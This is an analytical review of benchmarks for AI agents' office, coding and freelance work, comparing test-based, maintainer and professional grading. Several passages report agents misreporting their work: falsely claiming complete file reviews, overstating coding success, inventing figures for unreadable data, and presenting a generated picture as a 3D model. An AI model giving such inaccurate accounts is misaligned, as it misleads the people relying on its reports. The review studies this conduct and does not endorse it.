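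The gap in quality also appears in newer office tests. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with junior office workers on 100 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and slides. The best model scored 17.9 out of 100, and the people scored 27.8. The comparison favours the people because it uses the best of at least two human submissions for each task and includes no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. All five models cost at least 74% less than a person. Four also took 78% to 92% less time, but MiniMax M3 was almost as slow as the office workers.

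Results on the same benchmark suggest that code suits long office tasks better than the screen does. An agent based on Kimi K2.6 scored 14.4 using code alone, 13.8 using code and the screen, and 0.8 using the screen alone. On OSWorld's shorter office tasks, the combination did best and code alone did worst.

Agents also still struggle with the formats people use. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) calls a document by Comet, the best agent in the study, "unpresentable" because of its deeply nested bullet points. It also compares results on five tasks in Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. For an event poster, the agent earned 175 of 185 points in Microsoft's software and 100 in Google's. The assignment was the same, so the choice of software probably explains much of the difference, although the difference could also be due to chance.

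*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) adds evidence for the second reading, describing a case much like the bills. An agent based on MiniMax M3 was combining the results of several scientific studies, but some of the numbers were in images it couldn't read. It filled the gaps with figures based partly on assumptions, then reported precise effects and confidence intervals. The agent did label the step a "reconstruction", and the paper describes this type of fault as rare.

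False claims about finished work are much more common. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review sets of files and say what they had covered. One task was a security audit of a billing service. The files were short enough for every model to read in full. A file counted as covered if the agent saw at least one line unique to that file.

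In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file completely. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed deliberately planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered every file, although an agent can sometimes do a good review without opening every file.

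Agents also make such claims about code they have written. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the unfaithful claims it examined overstated the agent's success. In one case, the agent had to let users choose a domain from a drop-down list. It changed one form, checked that the software still built, and reported that all the changes were in place, but users still had to type the domain elsewhere on the same page.

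## Maintainers' review of code that passed the tests

Passing tests are better evidence that an agent's code is finished than the agent's own report, but they don't show whether a project's maintainers would merge it. In March 2026, METR published an experiment in which maintainers reviewed patches from SWE-bench Verified to find out how many of the "resolved" tasks had a patch they would accept.

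METR recruited four active maintainers by email. Two work on the machine learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. The experiment covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest from late 2025.

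METR uploaded each patch to a private GitHub copy of the project as it stood at the time of the issue. The maintainers accepted the patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to something they could merge. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly. The maintainers often saw several patches for the same issue, but METR found no sign that this made them stricter or more lenient.

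METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch, because reviewers may treat AI-written code differently. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 146 respondents were less willing to accept an AI-generated refactor (a rewrite that leaves the program's behaviour unchanged) than a human one, and 21 were more willing, even though both had passed automated checks. The survey always asked about the AI version second and worded the two questions differently, so it probably overstates the effect. METR's maintainers could still have guessed who wrote some of the patches from the style of the code.

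### Correcting for inconsistent reviewers

Two maintainers can disagree about the same patch, and one maintainer can change their mind. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only about 68% of them. On average they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to mergeable, so many of the rejections probably concerned finishing touches.

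METR then divided every merge rate by this baseline:

adjusted merge rate = raw merge rate ÷ 0.68

If maintainers accept a model's patches for 34% of tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%. The adjustment doesn't change the test scores, because all the human patches passed the tests.

Adjusted merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers accepted patches for about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches even after the adjustment, but these averages imply a share closer to 40%.

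The 68% baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches, and METR's standard error does not account for this. The baseline's 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The gap is therefore very likely real, but its size is much less certain than the standard error suggests. Some maintainers may also have recognised human patches that were already in their projects. If that made them more lenient, the baseline is too high and the true gap is smaller.

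METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked 31 failed patches covering 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This supports the assumption, but METR didn't pick the patches at random, and OpenAI found overly strict tests elsewhere in the same benchmark.

The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the large gap for pytest may partly reflect one person's standards.

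### Progress from one model to the next

Merge rates also seemed to improve more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year. The standard error is 5.5, so the difference is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. It depends on which models and projects METR included. Among models that were the best available at release, which excludes GPT-5, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). For scikit-learn alone, merge rates improved faster than test scores.

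METR also estimated each model's 50% time horizon, first with the tests as the grader and then with the maintainers:

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

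The time horizons are rough estimates, because SWE-bench tasks vary little in length and METR had to extrapolate, but they show how much the choice of grader matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated horizon is nearly an hour when tests grade its code and a few minutes when maintainers do.

Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* used METR's merge rates to reach the much stronger conclusion that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. The post compared how well a rising line, a line with a single step and a flat line each predicted a model's merge rate from the other models' rates. The flat line had the smallest error (0.0100, against 0.0129 for the rising line).

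Five models are too few to show that the merge rate is flat. With so few, a flat line can score better than a sloped one simply because it has fewer quantities to estimate. A reader who replied to *Are LLMs not getting better?* also questioned the choice of models, since three were Sonnets, Anthropic's mid-sized line. A flat merge rate can also hide progress. The rate barely rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but many patches went from failing the tests to being rejected only for poor code quality.

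### Reasons for rejection

The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: the patch didn't fix the issue, it broke other code, or the code was poor, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without properly fixing the issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly in code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

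The first two causes show a lack of competence. A bug harms the software's users whether a person or an agent maintains it. Poor code quality is harder to classify because it ranges from a fragile design to an unusual layout.

METR's progress estimates help separate minor objections from serious ones. When METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to mergeable, the uncorrected gap fell from 34.9 points to 23.8. Minor objections therefore account for only about 11 of the 35 points, and the other 24 came from patches that needed more work.

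METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) looked at each fault separately. It tested an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from METR's developer productivity trial, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and three from the Python testing library hypothesis. The agent passed the human-written tests in 38% of its runs. METR staff then reviewed one run for each of 15 tasks and judged none of the patches mergeable.

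Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, two had other quality problems, and one had a fault in its main function. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on a task. Although none of the four was mergeable, the true merge rate could still be as high as about 50%, so the result did little more than justify a larger study. The tasks were also far bigger than those in the 2026 experiment, as the human patches averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17.

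One of the four patches added a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji. The function behaved exactly like the human version, but it repeated work that another function in the library already did, and it included unnecessary checks. METR estimated that fixing the patch would take 15 minutes. Repeated code becomes a problem after the merge, when a person or an agent corrects a bug in one copy and misses the other.

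METR had told the agent to run the projects' formatting checks, but 11 of the 15 patches still had formatting or typing problems. Although formatting is closer to pure convention, an agent that doesn't follow such an instruction might worry even someone who doesn't care how code is laid out.

In *SWE-Gate*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested maintainers' requirements other than style. They collected requests from real code reviews and discarded those about formatting, naming and documentation. In one review, a contributor to the data library Pydantic had written a working feature that changed a public format other programs relied on. The reviewer asked for an extra parameter instead, so that those programs would keep working.

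He and colleagues turned requests like this into 303 tasks, each with two sets of tests, one for the fix and one for the reviewer's requirement. The agents received the requirement in writing. Of 644 patches that fixed the problem, 221 (34%) broke the requirement. The rate on ordinary tasks is probably lower, because the researchers kept only tasks where a plausible fix could violate the requirement, and AI models created the bugs. But house style and unstated rules can't explain these failures.

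### Whether readable code matters to agents

People like short functions and clear names because they can remember only so much at once. If agents take over maintenance, some of these preferences could stop mattering. METR raised this possibility in 2025, noting that AI systems have better short-term memory than people and work faster and more cheaply. It thought this somewhat unlikely, because documentation, tests and clean code seem useful to anyone as a project grows.

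Some evidence comes from studies using CodeHealth, the company CodeScene's score for how easy code is to maintain. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) tested AI models on refactoring code with high and low scores. Medium-sized models broke the healthier code significantly less often. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, showed no significant difference, though it tended to make cautious changes. *Code Health in LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) likewise found that AI tools do better in healthy code, and suggests that unhealthy code may cost more because the model has to process more text.

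Other measures give less consistent results. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites work by Ramirez and Ekler, who found that the relationship between the Maintainability Index and agents' success on a smaller version of SWE-bench varied in strength from model to model. These scores therefore can't show which of a maintainer's objections an agent could safely ignore.

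Agents don't reliably improve maintainability scores when they try to make code more readable. *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?* (2026) examined 403 changes that agents had described as readability improvements and found that the Maintainability Index fell in 56.1% of them. The index may be partly at fault, since its formula doesn't measure whether a new comment or a clearer name helps the reader.

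A better test is whether agents can keep building on their own code. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* measures this with 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints, and tracks how bloated the code becomes. GPT-6 Astra solved 69.4% of the checkpoints when only core functions counted, but 16.3% under the strictest measure. Bloat may not have caused the failures. Still, there is little reason to stop caring about how easy code is to extend when agents struggle this much to extend it.

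For now, most of the maintainers' objections about code quality seem to belong in a test of software engineering, and tests that check only how code behaves leave out part of the job. The case for including these objections is strongest when they concern compatibility, duplicated code or fragile design, and weakest when they concern layout.

### What METR's result leaves open

The agents each had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after feedback. METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The merge rate is therefore a reasonable forecast for a team that uses an agent's first attempt unchanged, but a poor estimate of what an agent could do with a reviewer's help.

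The reviews also differed from ordinary ones. The projects were in an old state, so the maintainers couldn't run the automated checks they normally rely on, although METR told them the patches had passed tests. METR also told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

Maintainers' standards differ and may change as agents write and review more code. One commenter on *Are LLMs not getting better?* automatically merges every AI-written change to a one-person project and deals with problems later, accepting worse code in return for speed. Both METR studies used large, established projects, where a careless change can affect many people.

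### Newer models and other measures

The newest model in METR's experiment was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the experiment's merge rates are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The closest substitute for those agents is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-source maintainers wrote the tasks and grading criteria for their own projects, spending more than 40 hours on each task. A patch scores zero if it fails any "blocker", a criterion that must be met before a merge. Otherwise, its score depends on which weighted criteria it meets. Tests check behaviour, and an AI model judges qualities such as readability.

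In one task, the agent has to send all of a program's warnings through a new function called LOG_WARNING. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the rest directly to the same place. The user sees no difference, but the patch fails a blocker. If someone later changes the function to write warnings to a file, the long warning will be split between the file and the screen. The maintainers' objection to this design would apply equally if an agent made the later change.

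Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and stricter criteria, including some for thoroughness. For example, if the same bug exists in two places and the instructions mention only one, the agent should fix both. These are some of the scores:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
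| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

These scores are not merge rates, because a patch can clear every blocker and still lose points. The share of Claude Opus 5.5's patches that cleared every blocker is therefore at least 45.5% and may be well above that. Human patches might not score 100% either. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, and Cognition's checks often found subtle faults in the merged code.

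The low scores also don't isolate code quality, because the tasks are hard in other ways. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 89.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 57.9% on the newer Terminal-Bench 4, which uses automated tests. Measuring how much the stricter standard lowers scores requires a comparison like METR's, in which tests and maintainers judge the same patches. SWE-2, Cognition's own model, ranked third in its table on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and fifth on Terminal-Bench 4, so the older version may have overstated its relative ability.

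Merge rates on GitHub are much higher. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) found that projects merged 71.5% of 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents, with rates ranging from 43.0% for GitHub Copilot to 82.6% for OpenAI Codex. But many of these merges involved less scrutiny or more help than METR's maintainers gave. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites studies that found that most AI-written pull requests get no human review, and that people revised nearly half of Claude Code's merged pull requests before merging them. People also choose which tasks to give an agent, so these tasks may be easier.

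Tracking code after it is merged avoids some of these problems. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 and found that projects later reversed 6.1% of those by Codex, about half the rate for those by humans. Code from the five agents together was also less likely than human code to contain warning signs of security problems, such as passwords written into the program. Projects reverse a change only when somebody notices a fault and thinks the change is worth undoing, so reversal rates could miss the duplicated and fragile code that METR's maintainers rejected.

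## Professionals' grades of finished deliverables

Most office work has no test suite, and a price quotation or a floor plan can be right in many ways, so some benchmarks pay professionals to judge the finished files. Two of these benchmarks, both released in 2025, gave very different results for GPT-5. It won 39% of its comparisons with professionals on OpenAI's GDPval but completed only 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

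### How GDPval works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). From each sector, it took the occupations with the highest total pay, provided that at least 60% of the occupation's tasks were digital. This left 44 occupations, including software developers and reporters.

People with at least four years' experience in their occupation (14 on average) wrote tasks based on their own work. Each occupation has 30 tasks, for a total of 1,320, and each task went through about five reviews. A task has a request, often some reference files, and a deliverable by a professional. The work takes a person about seven hours on average. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes one task in which the agent, as an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer,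 has to send a prospective client a quotation. It gets the client's request and a price list in Excel, and has to look up World Health Organization standards online.

For the main results, professionals graded 220 of the tasks, five from each occupation. A grader from the same occupation saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, and ranked the deliverables. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. At launch, every model attempted each task three times and three people graded each attempt, which made 1,980 comparisons per model. Graders could sometimes guess where a file came from. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, for example, and Grok occasionally gave its own name.

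Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result at launch, with graders rating its work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). Brand and Burnham thought Claude Opus 4.6 might score higher, because it was well ahead of GPT-5.2 in a version of the test from the company Artificial Analysis. That version uses an AI judge and compares agents only with each other, so it doesn't measure how they compare with people.

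Any single verdict is unreliable. Patwardhan and colleagues found that two graders agreed about the same deliverable 71% of the time, counting a win against a tie as half an agreement. Graders who picked winners at random would agree 50% of the time. Averaging nearly 2,000 comparisons removes much of this noise, but not a preference that most graders share, such as a liking for attractive slides.

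### How much formatting affected the grades

Patwardhan and colleagues grouped the graders' written reasons for preferring the human's work. Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 lost most often because they hadn't followed the instructions. GPT-5 lost mainly because of its formatting, although it was one of the two most accurate models. Claude was strongest on appearance and did best on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, while GPT-5 did best on plain text. Much of Claude's overall lead may therefore come from layout, though the plain-text tasks also tend to come from different occupations.

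The team then gave GPT-5 a long prompt about checking its work that contained no professional knowledge. They told it to convert every document to images and look for cut-off or overlapping text. They also told it to use common fonts, write concisely, and avoid special characters, including one kind of hyphen that some computers display badly.

After the change, agents looked at their own files in 97% of cases, up from 15%. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of GPT-5's PDFs disappeared. The rate of egregious formatting errors in PowerPoint files fell from 86% to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points.

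So some of GPT-5's losses had little to do with whether it understood the job, though it is hard to tell how many from the five-point gain. Most of the PowerPoint files still had bad formatting errors, so fixing every error might have produced a larger gain. But the prompt also told the agent to check its work against the instructions, and some of the gain may have come from that. Showing graders the same content in two layouts would better isolate the effect of formatting.

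The graders had good reason to mark down a PDF full of black squares, since a client would have had trouble reading it. But these losses matter much less to a company that feeds the numbers straight into another program.

### Usable work and the time it saves

Work that loses a comparison can still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals to look again at a sample of GPT-5's losses. In about 48% of the ratings, they found GPT-5's work good enough to use but weaker than the professional's, and in about 23% they thought it was better. They rated it bad or worse in about 29%, including about 3% where it would have been catastrophic in real life, such as a wrong diagnosis.

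If the sample was typical, about four-fifths of all GPT-5 deliverables were usable, more than twice the model's win rate. A company that only needs acceptable work might learn more from the usable share than from the win rate.

Someone still has to find out which deliverables are usable, and that takes time. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how long a task takes if a professional tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole job by hand if it isn't good enough:

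expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

On the graded tasks, professionals needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work without help and 109 minutes to review a model's output. GPT-5 took four or five minutes, about 90 times as fast as a person, but its win rate was 39%. If a professional reviews GPT-5's output and does the task unaided whenever that output loses, the expected time is about 360 minutes, just 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, and using it this way made the work slower.

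Review time also limits how much a better model can speed up the work. If GPT-5 had won every comparison but a professional had still spent 109 minutes checking each result, the work would have gone only about 3.6 times as fast.

The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because a professional would often repair a weak draft instead of starting again. It also leaves out the time people spend reviewing each other's work. But it's too optimistic in another respect, because it doesn't count the harm from a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses.

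### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) mostly from work that freelancers had already done for clients. They bought samples of this work from people on Upwork and added some projects from other sources. They kept 240 projects, each with the brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. The professionals had spent a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours per project, and the median price was $200.

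In one project, the client wants a 3D model and realistic pictures of an existing engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. In another, the agent has to make a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, using a voiceover the client supplies. Visual and audio work like this is overrepresented in the benchmark because evaluators have to be able to inspect the result in a web browser. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end programming for that reason. They also left out work that involves talking to the client or working in a team.

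Three evaluators compare each agent's deliverable with the professional's. They decide by majority whether it meets the brief as well as the professional's version does, and well enough that a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass. Manus, the best agent at launch, passed 2.5%, or six of 240 projects.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval, but two evaluators who each passed 3% of deliverables at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Agreement was more informative in a separate exercise, where evaluators compared two agents' deliverables and could also call them equal. They agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance.

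The evaluators also spent an average of only 11.4 minutes on projects that had often taken days. That's long enough to notice a half-finished video, but perhaps not a wrong measurement deep in a technical drawing. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as agents improved, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

They also sorted the reasons for failure in roughly 400 evaluations. A deliverable could have more than one fault:

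| Fault | Share of deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% |
| Corrupt or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Others drew childlike pictures out of simple shapes, or produced a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next.

Most of these failures are substantive, not just problems with formatting. A corrupt file might contain good work, but an eight-second video is far short of the eight minutes requested, and a client who orders an animation is paying for how it looks. The agents did better on jobs such as separating vocals from music, making logos, writing reports and coding interactive charts.

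### From 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year

RLI scores rose slowly at first and then very fast:

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July result comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Center developed the benchmark with Scale AI. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) gives the November score from Anthropic's published comparisons, along with scores of 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

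Some of the early rise came from better scaffolds. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had only an hour per project and little of the software they needed, and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page lists a budget of $30 per task. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of at least $50. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent the work back for revision. The Center for AI Safety found this second agent especially useful because agents tend to overrate their own output.

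Better scaffolds can't explain the whole rise, though. Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4% after the team extended the time limit and installed more software. In the July tests, Claude Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Claude Opus 4.8 with the same kind of scaffold, although its budget was $150 per project instead of $50 because it costs more to run.

The 94.4% agreement from 2025 is weak evidence of how reliable the newest scores are. Almost every deliverable was obviously bad then, so a few careless verdicts would have made little difference. The pass rate is now 41.3%, so there are probably many more borderline cases. The score also doesn't mean that agents could do 41.3% of freelance work, since the benchmark excludes every project that requires talking to the client.

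### What fixed checks and experts miss

Expert grading is expensive, so other benchmarks of professional work check answers against a written list of what a good answer must contain. Agents' Last Exam scores long professional tasks with deterministic code, so the same file always gets the same score and no grader can be swayed by an attractive layout.

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *JobBench*, use fixed criteria with an AI judge. Their benchmark has 130 tasks in 35 occupations, with an average of 35.6 yes-or-no criteria per task. Each criterion concerns a particular number, a step in the reasoning or a professional judgement. Li and colleagues link related criteria into chains, and the agent gets credit for a chain only if it meets every criterion in it:

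task score = Σ(w × z) ÷ Σw

Here w is the weight of a chain, and z is 1 if the whole chain passes and 0 otherwise. An agent that reaches the right conclusion but skips a check on its method gets no credit for that chain. This makes it harder for a report that merely sounds right to earn marks.

Fixed criteria work well for facts with one right answer. If a price quote uses last year's shipping rate, a program will catch the mistake every time, as long as someone included a check for it. An expert comparing two quotes might not notice the outdated rate and might choose the quote that looks better.

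But an expert can notice a fault that nobody predicted. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics for the RLI and found that a deliverable could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards. Claude Fable 5's engagement ring, for example, was far better than those of earlier models, but the Center for AI Safety called its rounded prongs low-effort and unprofessional. A checklist covering only the shape of the stone and the colour of the gold would have missed this fault.

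Experts can also miss flaws in a deliverable, especially if they judge it only by its appearance. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking picture of a redesigned bathroom. The picture was supposed to show the project's 3D model, but it came from an image generator, and the actual model was crude and misshapen. An evaluator had to open the model to discover this.

This kind of inspection is hard for AI judges. The Center for AI Safety built one that opened the files in real applications, and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for four earlier models matched the human evaluators' rate. On newer models, it passed more than twice as many projects as people did, 17.9% compared with 6.25% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% compared with 8.33% for Claude Opus 4.8. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could be useful for comparing them but not for estimating how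 much work they can do.

GDPval's automated grader, which is based on GPT-5, agreed with professionals 66% of the time overall, not far below the professionals' 71% agreement with each other. But it agreed with them less when grading the work of OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers.

JobBench's judge was tested less rigorously. Li and colleagues compared its scores with those of a stronger AI model and found them almost the same. This shows that the cheaper judge can replace the more expensive one, but both could make the same mistakes.

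### Why the scores differ so much

The same model can look nearly as good as a professional on one of these tests and almost useless on another:

| Benchmark | How it grades | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professionals compare it with a person's work | 39% | 71% |
| JobBench, harder half | AI judge applies fixed criteria | 8.5% | 30.5% |
| Remote Labor Index | Evaluators decide whether a client would accept it | 1.7% | 2.5% |

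The settings differ between tests, and GPT-5.2's 71% on GDPval includes ties (it won 50% outright). Even so, GPT-5.2 did much better than GPT-5 on GDPval and JobBench, while on the RLI it completed six projects and GPT-5 completed four.

Task length is probably not the main reason agents do worse on the RLI than on GDPval, although RLI projects take people about four times as long. Models win less often on longer tasks within GDPval, but the Center for AI Safety found that success rates within the RLI stayed flat or rose slightly as the hours a person needed increased. The agents couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which a musician can do fairly quickly, but they could finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Tasks in APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and corporate law, take people only about two hours, but the best agent in February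 2026 scored 30%.

Context explains more of the difference between GDPval and tests like APEX-Agents. GDPval gives the agent only the relevant files, while APEX-Agents mixes them with duplicates, half-finished projects and documents about other clients. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of context by cutting GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing hints about where to find data, how to approach the task and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out what it needed. Nobody in an office writes such complete instructions for every job, so the full prompts probably make agents look more useful than they would be there.

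Context can't explain the low RLI scores, however. RLI briefs also include everything the agent needs, much as a freelancer would expect.

The different grading standards don't explain the gap between GDPval and RLI scores either. Grading GDPval by the RLI's standard, whether a client would accept the work, instead of whether it is better than a professional's version, would probably raise GDPval scores and widen the gap. When professionals looked again at GPT-5's losing deliverables on GDPval, they rated about 71% as at least good enough to use.

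The best explanation is that the benchmarks test different kinds of work. GDPval mostly requires text and office documents, which models can write directly or produce with code. The RLI requires animation, music, 3D models and other things that an agent has to look at or listen to while it works. Brand and Burnham note that models are generally weaker at such tasks, and many of the RLI failures involved agents that couldn't check their own sound or pictures. If this explanation is right, the jump to 41.3% may show that agents have become much better at producing and checking this kind of material. It would be weaker evidence of a similar improvement in accounting or law.

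All these tests leave out much of an employee's work. The agent gets one set of instructions and hands in one set of files, without asking questions or receiving feedback. Brand and Burnham expect progress on these tests to make AI more useful as an assistant for separate tasks, while people spend more time planning and checking. In Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), none of the six models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

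### Which work a benchmark should include

The choice of tasks affects a score as much as the grading does. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks in total, with the US labour market. The researchers used GPT-5 to match a sample of the tasks to categories of work and skills from the O\*NET database. They then compared the number of tasks in each category with the number of people who do that work and what they earn.

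The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, a field that accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Other fields got little attention even though much of their work is digital:

| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Benchmarks covered skills just as unevenly. They focused mostly on finding information and working with computers, and largely ignored dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs. Wang and colleagues suggest that benchmark builders choose tasks that are easy to describe and check, as software tasks tend to be.

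These figures describe the supply of benchmark tasks rather than what AI developers work on. The count gives a task from an obscure benchmark as much weight as one from SWE-bench, which most developers watch closely. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, better programming can also help an agent in other fields, because so much office work can be done with code. But a SWE-bench score doesn't measure whether an agent can identify the clauses that would concern a lawyer.

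GDPval was among the broadest of the 43 benchmarks. Its 220 public tasks covered 47.8% of the categories of work and 58.5% of the skills, compared with 13.0% and 17.1% for SWE-bench. A single task is enough for a category to count as covered, so these percentages show how varied the tasks are, not whether the mix of tasks matches the mix of jobs.

Benchmark builders disagree about what mix of tasks a benchmark should have. Weighting by employment would show how many people's work an agent could affect, while weighting by pay would emphasize well-paid fields such as management. GDPval chooses occupations by total pay but gives each one the same number of tasks, so a 74% score doesn't mean an agent can do work worth 74% of those occupations' wages.

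Weighting projects by their dollar value can change the result a lot. At the RLI's launch, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but those projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 completed the same number of projects, but Claude's were worth $1,280 and Grok's $858.

Li and colleagues object to choosing tasks by economic value alone, because doing so treats the agent as a replacement for the worker. For JobBench, they started with a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated how much they would like AI to take over each of their duties. Reporters, for instance, wanted help checking facts against reference material. In the resulting task, the agent must compare several years of water-quality data with official guidance, find the communities most at risk and assemble material for a story. When JobBench launched, the best agent, Claude Opus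 4.7, scored 45.9% on the harder half of the benchmark.

Li and colleagues contrast this with a GDPval task in which the agent edits an article from a prepared packet of sources. They think the GDPval task begins after the most burdensome part of the job is over. This is a good criticism of that task. JobBench begins closer to the raw inputs, so its score is more informative about an agent that will have to find and reconcile the evidence itself. But GDPval has 30 tasks for each occupation, and one example can't show that they all start too late.

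Li and colleagues also considered economic value when choosing occupations for JobBench. They kept occupations whose workers gave an average rating above 3 out of 5, then ranked them by total wages. They also kept only tasks on which the agents' attempts, taken together, had passed more than 90% of the rubrics. This helped remove impossible tasks, but it probably also removed some real work that was too hard for the agents of the time.

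A survey of workers is useful to a company that wants to build a tool people will welcome, but less useful for predicting how AI will affect employment, because employers often decide which work to automate and may not share their employees' preferences. A sample of tasks based on jobs and pay seems better for that purpose, even if it includes some tasks that people would rather keep.

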